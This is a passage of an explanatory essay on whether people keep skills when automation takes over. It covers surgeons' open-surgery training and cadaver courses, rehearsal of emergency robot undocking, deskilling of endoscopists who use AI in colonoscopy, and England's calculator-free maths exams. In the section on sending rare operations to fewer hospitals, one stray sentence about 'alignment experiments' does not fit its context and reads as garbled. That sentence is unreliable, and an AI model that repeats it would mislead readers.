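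The minimums also apply only to training. An airline pilot has to repeat stall recoveries every two years, but the minimums don't require a surgeon to do another thoracotomy after the five in training. They may help some surgeons learn open skills they would otherwise never learn, but they cannot prevent surgeons from losing those skills later in their careers.

### Courses on cadavers, animals and models

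The best-studied course is the one-day Advanced Surgical Skills for Exposure in Trauma (ASSET), in which surgeons use cadavers to practise reaching injured blood vessels quickly. In *Performance of Vascular Exposure and Fasciotomy Among Surgical Residents*, Mackenzie, Garofalo and colleagues (2017) tested 40 trainees on fresh cadavers before the course and again within four weeks after it, then retested 38 of them 12 to 18 months later.

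The trainees had to expose arteries in the upper arm, armpit and groin, and perform a fasciotomy, which means cutting open the tight tissue around the lower leg muscles to relieve dangerous pressure. Two trained evaluators scored them using a standard script. AHRQ PSNet's *Performance of Vascular Exposure and Fasciotomy Among Surgical Residents* (2018), a US government summary, describes the improvement as measurable but variable. According to the summary, the trainees kept the skills for up to 18 months because they gained more experience after the course.

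*Enhanced Training Benefits of Video Recording Surgery With Automated Hand Motion Analysis* reports that before the course, two of the trainees could not expose the armpit artery within the 20 minutes allowed, because neither cut through the small chest muscle over it. They averaged about ten minutes just after the course and under eight at the final test, compared with just over five for two experts. Two trainees are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a surgeon can fail an emergency procedure because they don't know one piece of anatomy.

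The study had no group of trainees who skipped the course, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test or from ordinary training. It also measured performance on cadavers, which do not bleed, rather than patient outcomes.

Mackenzie, Bowyer and colleagues (2018), in *Cadaver-Based Trauma Procedural Skills Training*, then compared these trainees with surgeons who had taken the course longer ago:

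| Group | Number tested | Average time since the course | Result on the artery procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 38 | 14 months | Better than the practising surgeons |
| Practising surgeons | 35 | 30 months | Lowest scores, most critical errors |
| Experts | 10 | 46 months | Better than the practising surgeons, and fastest to control the vessel |

The experts had taken the course longest ago, so time alone cannot explain these results. In the researchers' model, low scores were associated with little trauma experience since the course, but not with how long ago surgeons had taken it. This suggests that a cadaver course preserves skills only if surgeons keep using them, which is a problem for surgeons who take such courses precisely because they rarely see these injuries.

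However, the researchers tested the practising surgeons only once, so these surgeons may have been worse to begin with. The experts were presumably better before they took the course.

Surgeons who took more than 20 minutes to control an artery tended to have misjudged the landmarks on the body and cut the skin in the wrong place. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore suggest that surgeons review where to cut, including experts who rarely do these procedures. This pattern resembles the finding that pilots' hand-eye skills outlast their memory of procedures. Surgeons could review landmarks far more often than hospitals could provide cadavers, but the researchers did not test whether such review would be enough.

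General experience does not seem to make up for a lack of specific practice. In *Emergency access to the subclavian vessels by non-thoracic surgeons* (2026), only a third of participants could find and secure both large vessels beneath the collarbone on the first day of a cadaver course. After supervised repetition, more than three quarters could. Senior surgeons did no better than junior ones. The second test came during the same training, so it does not measure how long surgeons remember the procedure.

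The evidence for many other courses comes from participants' assessments of themselves. *Validation of cadaver-based trauma surgery training for lifelong skill development* followed 117 clinicians who took a cadaver course in Japan between 2017 and 2023. They felt more confident in 21 trauma techniques after the course and still did six months later.

The same limitation applies to a German skills laboratory where trainees practise vascular surgery on models and animals. *Development and evaluation of a surgical skills lab for trainee surgeons* reports that trainees rated their ability on the laboratory exercises at around 2 out of 5 before the course and 4 afterwards. ATOM (Advanced Trauma Operative Management), a course in which surgeons repair wounds in anaesthetised pigs, benefits from using living animals because they bleed. But a surgeon who feels ready after any of these courses may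 not be, just as Gillen's pilots were more confident about flying on raw data than their grades justified.

### Rehearsing the switch from robot to open surgery

When something goes wrong in a robotic operation, the machine's arms are in the way and some of its instruments are inside the patient. The team has to undock the robot (detach it and move it aside). Pulling out an instrument that is holding a bleeding vessel closed can make the emergency much worse.

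Ryan and colleagues asked 52 surgeons, assistants and other experts how to undock a surgical robot safely in an emergency. Two thirds had been through at least one emergency undocking, but only 54% worked in a unit with a formal protocol for it. Over several rounds of voting, at least 80% of voters agreed on each of 37 statements. The surgeon should declare the emergency aloud and name any arm that is controlling bleeding, and the team should repeat which arm must stay. In most cases, nobody should remove that arm until the team has another way to control the bleeding. If the patient needs immediate access, a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed in.

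These steps are expert opinion, and the panel did not vote on their order, but studies of rehearsal suggest that practising a sequence helps. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a review, describes an experiment by Zattoni and colleagues in which teams ran 20 simulations of an emergency conversion to open surgery during robotic prostate surgery, and the time to convert fell by 55.2%. Slower conversions also had more errors, many of them because people did not know the order of tasks or got in each other's way. After the first simulation the teams assigned clearer roles and rearranged the operating theatre, so some of the gain came from a better plan rather than from practice.

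In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams rehearsed a cardiac arrest with the robot attached. By the third round, they started CPR after an average of 32 seconds, down from 58. The faster start could matter a great deal to a patient, but like the conversion times, it comes from repeated simulations of one emergency. The varied-practice experiment with pilots suggests that teams should also rehearse emergencies with different causes, without knowing in advance what will happen.

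Undocking drills teach a team to reach the patient quickly, but they also leave out the open operation, in which the surgeon has to find and stop the bleeding by hand. Argento and colleagues recommend rehearsing the whole conversion as a team, with a planned incision and the instruments for open surgery ready. A hospital could combine this with a cadaver course so that surgeons practise both the conversion and the open operation.

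### Sending rare operations to fewer hospitals

Hospitals can also preserve open surgery skills by giving all the rare cases to a few surgeons. If six hospitals each do only ten open aneurysm repairs a year, sending all 60 to two of them would triple the practice their surgeons get but leave surgeons at the other four with none.

This remedy has the most direct evidence on patient outcomes. *Beyond Volume Metrics* cites a German nationwide study by Trenner and colleagues, which found fewer deaths and complications at hospitals that treated more than 30 abdominal aortic aneurysms a year. Results were best at about 75 planned cases. But hospitals with more patients may also have better intensive care or more specialised staff, so practice may not explain the whole difference. *Simulation-Based Training in Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* gives a recommended minimum of 30 repairs a year at each centre,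 at least 15 of them open.

Concentrating open operations in a few hospitals works best when patients can wait and travel, as they can for a planned aneurysm repair. Most alignment experiments could also wait for a specialist. But a patient who is bleeding during an operation needs help immediately. Argento and colleagues argue that a hospital receiving chest emergencies needs surgeons who can open the chest, even if they rarely do so in planned operations. Sending planned open cases elsewhere makes it harder for those surgeons to stay ready.

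### Does every surgeon still need to operate openly?

Surgeons could reasonably stop learning open techniques if robots made it unnecessary to convert to open surgery partway through an operation. *The robotic era* (Huy, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that robots might do this for gallbladder removal. The study covered 636 patients at a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles, where many patients were older men at high risk of conversion. Before the hospital used a robot for these operations, surgeons converted 14.6% of those they started laparoscopically. Once they used the robot for every gallbladder removal, they converted none of 168. There were no bile duct injuries, and complications did not increase.

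This is impressive, particularly as three of the four surgeons were new to the robot. But the hospital also changed in other ways over those 12 years, and a true conversion rate of about 1% could still produce no conversions in the study's 285 robotic operations. Jones, Sanderfer and colleagues (2026) studied both urgent and planned gallbladder surgery and found no significant difference in conversion rates between robotic and laparoscopic operations after adjusting for differences between patients. In emergency colon surgery, robots seem to reduce conversions but do not eliminate them. *Robotic surgery in colorectal emergencies* cites US data in which surgeons converted 11.2% of robotic operations and 25.5% of laparoscopic ones.

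A low conversion rate also makes it harder to stay in practice. The four surgeons in Los Angeles each did about 12 gallbladder removals a year in the fully robotic period. If 1% needed conversion, each surgeon would convert about once every eight years. Bainbridge saw the same irony in the most reliable automated plants.

Surgeons may also have to work without a robot. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* found that robots took over from laparoscopy in one health system, with their share rising from 8.7% in 2017 to 66% in 2024, and that 62% of surgeons used only one method. A surgeon who can repair a hernia only with a robot is much less useful at a hospital without one. In many poorer countries, open surgery is still the usual method for chest operations because the equipment for other methods costs too much. Argento and colleagues point out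 that surgeons trained mostly on newer methods may later work in such places.

Trauma is the strongest reason for many surgeons to keep some skill in open surgery, but trainees may not see enough trauma operations. Engels, Versolatto and colleagues (2020), in *Cause for concern*, examined ten years of records at a Canadian trauma centre. The 35 trainees who finished their residency in that time were present for a median of five operations to open an injured patient's abdomen. US trainees must log at least ten trauma operations. Only 14 of the 35 Canadian trainees were present for that many of any kind at the centre, although some may have seen others elsewhere.

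I think the objection is right about many individual operations. Few surgeons need to be proficient in open gallbladder removal, and specialists can handle complex aortic repairs. But any surgeon who might face sudden bleeding must be able to open the patient quickly, find the vessel and control it. Potts and Valentine, quoted in MDedge's *Vascular training for general surgery residents continues downward trend*, similarly argue that all general surgeons should learn basic vascular skills, and say that programs cannot rely on operations alone to teach them. Nobody has established how often qualified surgeons should refresh these skills, but the ASSET results suggest that a single course is not enough for those who seldom use them.

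## Do doctors who use AI lose skill, and does working without it help?

Doctors may become worse at finding precancerous growths by eye after they start using AI, but the main studies disagree. Nobody has tested whether scheduled work without AI prevents such a loss. In a US survey that Scientific American describes, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

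Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can do part of this search by analysing the video live and marking possible polyps.

### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

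Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, after which the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on. The study of skill was not itself randomised. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

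Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

### Did the doctors get worse, or did the patients change?

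*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the main published criticisms of the study. The before and after groups had different patients, the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, only 19 doctors took part, and the study's other measures did not fall significantly.

The differences between patients are the most serious problem. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they could not adjust fully for why patients came, because the reason was not recorded for more than a third of them. Poland had also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.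 Colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

One of the study's less prominent results makes this more plausible. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have gone up. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own searching had weakened more than the software could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but cannot confirm it from their data.

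The missing withdrawal times matter because a doctor who hurries sees less. Hurrying would be a lapse in care rather than a loss of skill, and a longer break between patients might fix it.

The criticism about the other measures is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant but is a drop of about a fifth, the same proportion as in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did stay the same, so if the doctors missed more adenomas, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

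Three months is also very little time to lose a skill after decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue from this that nothing else is likely to have changed the doctors' ability so fast, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Attention could change much faster than skill. Their paper cites one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

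Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favorable interpretation in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors may search less for polyps because they are putting more effort into other tasks, such as exposing every part of the bowel lining. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it safe if hospitals preserve the unaided skills they still need. This could well happen, but detection with AI in Poland was no higher than before, so any such shift brought no visible benefit there.

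In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field still had to find out "whether this effect is genuine". The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not establish that AI made these doctors less skilled.

### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres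 or larger:

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

These results are reassuring but do not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, they are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The measure excludes the smallest polyps, where the software makes the most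 difference.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it looks more like a habit of waiting for the software's prompts than a loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, complicates this explanation. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors there presumably moved between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, yet their unassisted detection rates did not fall. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. But ordinary learning over the three years could have masked some harm.

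Other specialties have even less evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after AI exposure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among people who perform ultrasound scans. For mammography, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* calls for studies that follow trainee radiologists over time to see whether repeated use of AI makes them better at working without it or more dependent on it.

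### Which remedies has anyone tested?

Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." Doctors have proposed three main solutions, but no trial has shown that any of them preserves skill.

The first remedy, which is only a proposal, is to schedule time without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the software off. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov want regular sessions of this kind for trainees. Tsim and colleagues go further and propose that only human experts help with some training tasks, which they call "non-negotiable".

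The Polish centres came closest to trying required practice without AI, although for another purpose. After AI arrived, doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, which is far more unassisted work than a hospital would be likely to schedule as practice. If their skill really fell, frequent AI-free days were not enough to protect it. But nobody asked the doctors to treat those days as practice or told them what they had missed, and sessions with feedback might work better. The AI-free days may also have prevented a larger fall, but the study had no group that used AI all the time for comparison.

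The second proposal is for doctors to read first and then consult AI. Radiologists can do this easily with a stored scan. It is harder in colonoscopy, where the doctor normally inspects the bowel once, while withdrawing the scope, and a second look prolongs the procedure. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies of radiologists looking for small growths in the lungs, compared the two orders. Reading first added an average of 78 seconds per case, while showing the AI's marks from the start saved 11, though neither difference was statistically significant. The authors argue that reading first preserves radiologists' skills, but these figures measure only time and don't show whether it does.

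The third is to audit doctors' work without AI separately from their work with it, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, similarly recommends that clinics monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI. In the vote on this recommendation, 92% agreed. The society adds that a clinic might need a period without AI to measure doctors' own ability, and might consider removing the software if it does harm. The statement is advisory, and none of its six recommendations includes regular practice without AI.

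An audit can reveal a problem but doesn't fix it, and it requires many examinations. A clinic would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before AI and 34 after. A large clinic or a group of hospitals can therefore use an audit to detect a change, but the results will rarely show which doctor needs more practice.

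A proper trial of AI-free sessions would not be hard to design. Hospitals that already use AI all the time could randomly assign some doctors to work without it one day a week, with feedback, while the rest keep using it every day. After six months, all the doctors would do a set of examinations without AI. The group with no AI-free days would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacks.

### Is it fair to patients?

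Switching off a helpful tool so that a doctor can practise risks worse care for a patient who gains nothing from the practice. The Polish researchers judged their AI-free days acceptable because routine care included colonoscopy both with and without AI, but that argument gets weaker as AI becomes standard.

How much patients lose when doctors work without AI is uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. But studies of everyday practice have often found no benefit. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised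 trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a clinic examines 1,000 patients and turns the AI off for 100 of them. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, about eight fewer patients will have an adenoma found. Suppose also that this practice completely prevents a six-point drop in doctors' detection rate without AI. If that skill matters only when the software breaks down, the AI would have to be unavailable for about 135 of the other 900 examinations to make up for those eight patients, and few hospitals would tolerate software that unreliable.

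If practice without AI also makes doctors better when the AI is on, a gain of 0.9 points across the other 900 examinations would offset the loss during practice. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but it could, because the software can only mark what the camera shows. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current systems do not warn doctors who expose too little of the bowel lining or withdraw the scope too fast.

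Public debate has mostly been about breakdowns. Christensen (2026), in *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens*, reports that Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, wants doctors to know their field thoroughly so that they can take over when the technology fails. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, is less worried. He was once concerned that younger surgeons could not open an abdomen, but says that technology has since made this unnecessary for many complications. His optimism seems reasonable for breakdowns during colonoscopy, since a clinic can usually postpone a routine examination until the software works again. The stronger reason for doctors to keep the skill is to catch what the software misses when it is working.

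Trainees are a harder case. The European society says that doctors should have basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI, but makes no recommendation on when in training to introduce it. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors' patients benefited from AI, so keeping it from those doctors could harm patients the most. In the Danish trial, by contrast, only experts had a significant gain.

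Doctors could practise without AI by searching recordings of past colonoscopies for polyps and then checking which ones they had missed, without any patient getting a worse examination. This would train them to recognise polyps but not to steer the camera, so they would still have to learn on patients how to bring every part of the bowel into view.

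## What do calculator-free exams achieve?

Much like trainee doctors today, schoolchildren since the 1970s have had to learn a skill that a cheap machine already performs. An exam without calculators shows what they can work out for themselves and gives them a reason to practise. It is much less certain that such exams improve their arithmetic. The best research, which looked at calculators in lessons rather than exams, found that pupils who had learned with a calculator generally did about as well without one as other pupils, with possible exceptions among younger and weaker pupils.

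### Why a test makes people practise

A calculator-free exam requires students to calculate by hand on a set date, but lets them and their teachers decide how to prepare. Fluent students can practice very little, while struggling students have to practice more. A quota of hours would require the same amount of practice from both.

Advice alone doesn't create the same pressure to practise. Pilots who follow the FAA's advice to fly by hand risk being flagged for their mistakes. Students can make mistakes in practice without penalty, but they lose marks in the exam if they don't practise. The exam also bans calculators, while some pilots' checks let pilots choose whether to use automation.

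The pressure to practise ends with the exam, though. Most people in England take their main school mathematics exam at about 16 and never have to do long division by hand again. A one-off exam may prevent never-skilling, but it does nothing to prevent deskilling later in life, which is why airline pilots have to repeat their checks.

### England's split exam

That exam is the GCSE, which tests students both with and without a calculator. Ofqual's *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2017), a set of binding rules from England's exam regulator, requires exam boards to give between 33% and 50% of the marks to questions that students must answer without a calculator. AQA, one of the boards, sets three 90-minute papers worth 80 marks each and bans calculators only in the first, so it just meets the minimum.

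Any topic can come up on any of AQA's papers, so students need to be able to do algebra, geometry and probability by hand, as well as arithmetic. Schools have their own reason to prepare them, since Ofqual says one purpose of GCSEs is to provide a basis for holding schools accountable.

But the three papers count equally towards a single grade, so students can make up for weak arithmetic elsewhere. A student with full marks on both calculator papers would have two thirds of the total even if they scored nothing on the first paper. Unassisted calculation therefore earns marks but is not required. That is reasonable for school mathematics, but a profession in which a skill is essential would need a separate pass mark for it.

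### The ban for 11-year-olds

England went further with younger children. In November 2012 the government announced that it would ban calculators from the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. Until then, one of the three tests had allowed them. Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* includes a question from that test about how much money Dev collects by selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each. Pupils have to see that they need to multiply, and without a calculator they also have to do the multiplication themselves.

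Elizabeth Truss, the minister responsible, said that children who relied too much on calculators missed a rigorous grounding in mental and written arithmetic. She wanted the ban to change lessons as well as the test. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* quotes her prediction that banning calculators would "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom".

The curriculum at the time suggested introducing calculators at age seven, according to WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012). A government review had concluded that schools should wait until near the end of primary school, and then give calculators only to pupils who were secure in arithmetic.

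Ministers supported the ban with figures showing that teachers allowed about 98% of ten-year-olds in England to use calculators in mathematics lessons, against an international average of 46%. The figures came from the 2007 round of TIMSS, a study that tests pupils in dozens of countries and surveys their teachers, and were five years old by then. They measured whether pupils were allowed to use calculators, not how much they relied on them, so a class that used calculators twice a term would count the same as one that used them every day.

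Teaching unions objected that pupils also need to learn when a calculator is the right tool. Christine Blower of the National Union of Teachers predicted that the ban would leave them "floundering in secondary school". Russell Hobby, who led the head teachers' association, thought the change need not be too disturbing if the government adjusted the questions and marking. But he also saw value in letting children concentrate on the problem instead of the sums.

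### What happens to pupils who learn with calculators

If using calculators in lessons weakened children's arithmetic, there would be a strong case for using an exam to discourage their use. Two meta-analyses have looked for this effect. Hembree and Dessart's (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington's (2003) covered 54. The studies, most of them American, compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who learned the same material without them.

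The results depended heavily on whether pupils could also use a calculator in the test. The figures below come from *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for the Education Endowment Foundation. They are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that pupils taught with calculators did better.

| Skill measured | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
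|---|---|---|
| Computation (Hembree and Dessart) | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Computation (Ellington) | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Understanding of the operations (Ellington) | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| All operational skills (Ellington) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Pupils who had a calculator in both lessons and tests had a clear advantage. Hodgen and colleagues describe this as a positive effect on "calculation skills", which seems generous, because the calculator did much of the calculating. In Ellington's results for computation, the advantage disappeared when pupils were tested without a calculator. However, the two columns draw on different sets of studies, so the gap between their figures is only a rough guide to how much of the performance came from the calculator.

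The column for tests without calculators is the relevant one for skill loss. It shows that, on average, pupils who had used calculators in lessons did no worse than pupils who had not. Both meta-analyses also found a small improvement in problem solving, of about 0.2, and a similar one in attitudes to mathematics.

However, these pupils were still learning arithmetic. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984), the doctoral dissertation behind the 1986 paper, says pupils used calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". The studies therefore show that schools can add a calculator to ordinary teaching without much harm. They provide little evidence about tools that can replace the practice altogether, such as an AI that writes the whole solution.

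Most of the studies in Ellington's analysis tested pupils straight after the teaching. Too few measured retention or transfer to other subjects to support a conclusion about either. Pupils taught with calculators might have done as well on the test as those taught without them, but forgotten more a year later.

### Younger and weaker pupils

Hembree and Dessart found that calculators did harm in one grade. In Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, pupils who used calculators scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on tests taken without them. Hembree wrote that sustained use at this age "appears to damage students' basic skills". One possible reason is that many children of this age are still learning to multiply and divide large numbers, so the calculator replaces practice they have not yet had.

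The result is statistically significant but rests on only seven studies. Hembree calculated 529 effects for the dissertation, and with that many, a few could easily be significant by chance.

An experiment described by Vanderbilt University (2008) makes the explanation more plausible. Third graders spent a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves, then checked them on a calculator, while others read the answers straight from the calculator. The second group got through more problems with fewer errors, so the lesson would have looked successful. On a later test, the children who could already multiply fairly well did equally well with either method, but those who were weak at multiplying did worse if they had read the answers from the calculator.

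Hembree and Dessart's results for low attainers point the same way, with a disadvantage of 0.11 on tests without calculators, but this could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the review that preceded England's ban was right to make calculator use depend on a pupil's existing skill. A ban in the test is less targeted, since it applies equally to children who have been fluent for years.

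Early calculator use does not have to be harmful. In the English project Calculator-Aware Number, children had calculators throughout primary school. Their teachers also taught them to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to use calculators responsibly, deciding for themselves when to do so. In a 1998 follow-up, Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent and used calculators less often than a comparison group. The schools had changed much besides access to calculators, so the teaching may account for most of the difference.

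The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* gives an example of such teaching. Before multiplying 4271.3 by 289.6 on a calculator, pupils should work out that the answer is roughly 4,000 times 300, or 1.2 million. If the display then reads about 123,000, they know they have pressed a wrong key. This is verification because the estimate does not come from the calculator. Estimating also takes much less skill than multiplying the exact numbers by hand.

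### Did the ban raise attainment?

No good evaluation of England's ban seems to exist. The chapter on calculators by Hodgen and colleagues, published four years after the ban took effect, cites none. The policy would be hard to evaluate because it applied across the country at once, which left no comparison group. It also changed the test, so scores from before and after 2014 do not measure the same thing.

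The closest evidence concerns whether pupils depended on calculators in the first place. Stacey (2014), in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*, describes how the National Foundation for Educational Research turned one of its tests for nine- and ten-year-olds into a non-calculator paper. Pupils who took it without a calculator scored slightly higher on average than pupils of similar ability who had taken it with a calculator two years earlier. They did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

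Stacey concludes that fears of dependence on calculators were largely unfounded. That is a fair reading, but the second group took the test after the government had announced the ban. Their teachers may already have been giving them more practice by hand, and the comparison cannot show whether part of the result was an early benefit of the policy.

Comparisons between countries do not settle whether restricting calculators improves maths performance, either. Ministers pointed to Hong Kong, which restricts calculators and came third in the PISA international tests. But Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) notes that Hungary and Slovenia also restricted them heavily and came 29th and 20th, while New Zealand, which was permissive, came 13th.

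Hodgen's 2012 analysis of the 2007 TIMSS data found that among pupils in the equivalent of Year 5, aged nine and ten, attainment was lower in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. But among Year 9 pupils, aged 13 and 14, countries with unrestricted use did better than those with a ban. This fits the Grade 4 result, but countries differ in far more than their calculator rules. TIMSS left its questions about calculator use out of the 2011 round, as Cambridge Assessment points out, so there is no comparable record of classroom use from just before the ban.

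### The case for allowing calculators throughout

The redesigned digital SAT, a US university admissions test run by College Board, allows calculators for all of the mathematics. The version that schools gave in spring 2022 had a 25-minute section without calculators, according to College Board's *Spring 2022 Digital SAT School Day Accommodated Testing Manual* (2022), although some students had permission to use a basic one.

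This is easier to defend for 17-year-olds than for nine-year-olds. Most 17-year-olds learned arithmetic long ago, and the evidence of harm comes from younger pupils. Hodgen and colleagues advise against daily calculator use in primary school but recommend more frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school. England's ban and the SAT's permission may both be sensible, because children take England's test while they are still learning arithmetic, whereas students take the SAT years later.

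Allowing calculators also lets examiners ask different questions. Ruthven, quoted in Tes' *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*, argues that calculators let people "tackle mathematical problems in new ways". In the same article, Terezinha Nunes of Oxford University warns that England's ban would shift testing towards calculation and away from mathematical reasoning. In the question about Dev's tickets, for example, a pupil without a calculator may get the wrong answer by choosing the wrong operation or by making a slip in the multiplication, and the mark does not show which.

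A split exam largely avoids this problem by testing both. It takes more exam time, and someone still has to decide how many marks the unassisted part should carry. Ofqual's range of 33% to 50% looks like a compromise, since the meta-analyses provide no basis for choosing a particular share.

### Exams and job interviews without AI

Some universities and employers have responded to AI in a similar way, with supervised written exams, oral exams and coding interviews in which candidates may not use it. Unlike most calculator bans, these are also meant to establish who did the work, because an essay or program that a student hands in may show very little about what the student can do.

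The three formats also test different skills. Supervised exams and coding interviews require people to produce the work themselves, while an oral exam may only require them to explain and defend it, even if an AI helped. An examiner can ask why a student chose one method over another or what would happen if an assumption were false, and can follow up on vague answers. Answering these questions is closer to checking a machine's output than writing everything from scratch is.

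The calculator research cannot show whether any of these tests change how people study. Neither meta-analysis was designed to compare pupils who expected a calculator-free exam with pupils who did not. A university could make that comparison for AI by randomly choosing some classes on a large course, telling them at the start of term that their midterm exam will be AI-free, and recording how much students in every class use AI while studying. An unannounced test without AI some months later would show whether any benefit from extra practice had lasted.

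An exam with a known date rewards cramming. Students could use AI all term, practise by hand for the last two weeks and still do well. Donovan and Radosevich's meta-analysis suggests they would learn more if they spread the same practice out. Several short tests during the term, some of them unannounced, would give them more reason to practise throughout.

Tests also lead people to practise whatever fits into the time allowed. An hour is enough to write a short function, but not to design and run an experiment, or to find errors in its data that only show up a week later. Before AI, many programmers already prepared for interviews by drilling small algorithm puzzles unlike their daily work. An AI-free interview may therefore produce people who are good at puzzles, which they have no reason to keep practising once they have the job. An employer who wants the skill to last would have to test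 it again, using tasks that resemble the work.

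## Is time without AI needed, or is it enough to use AI differently?

People who use AI for hints and explanations seem to learn about as much as people who work without it, while people who use it for answers learn less. Working without AI is therefore probably not the only way to build a skill. But learners who can get answers anytime tend to ask for more and more of them, even when they know this harms their learning. There is also very little evidence about experts, who need to keep their skills rather than build them.

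### Two views of what keeps a skill alive

On one view, people stay skilled only if they sometimes work without AI. The effort of solving a problem maintains the skill, and people don't make the full effort when AI can readily give them the answer. Hand-flying practice for pilots and calculator-free exams rest on similar reasoning.

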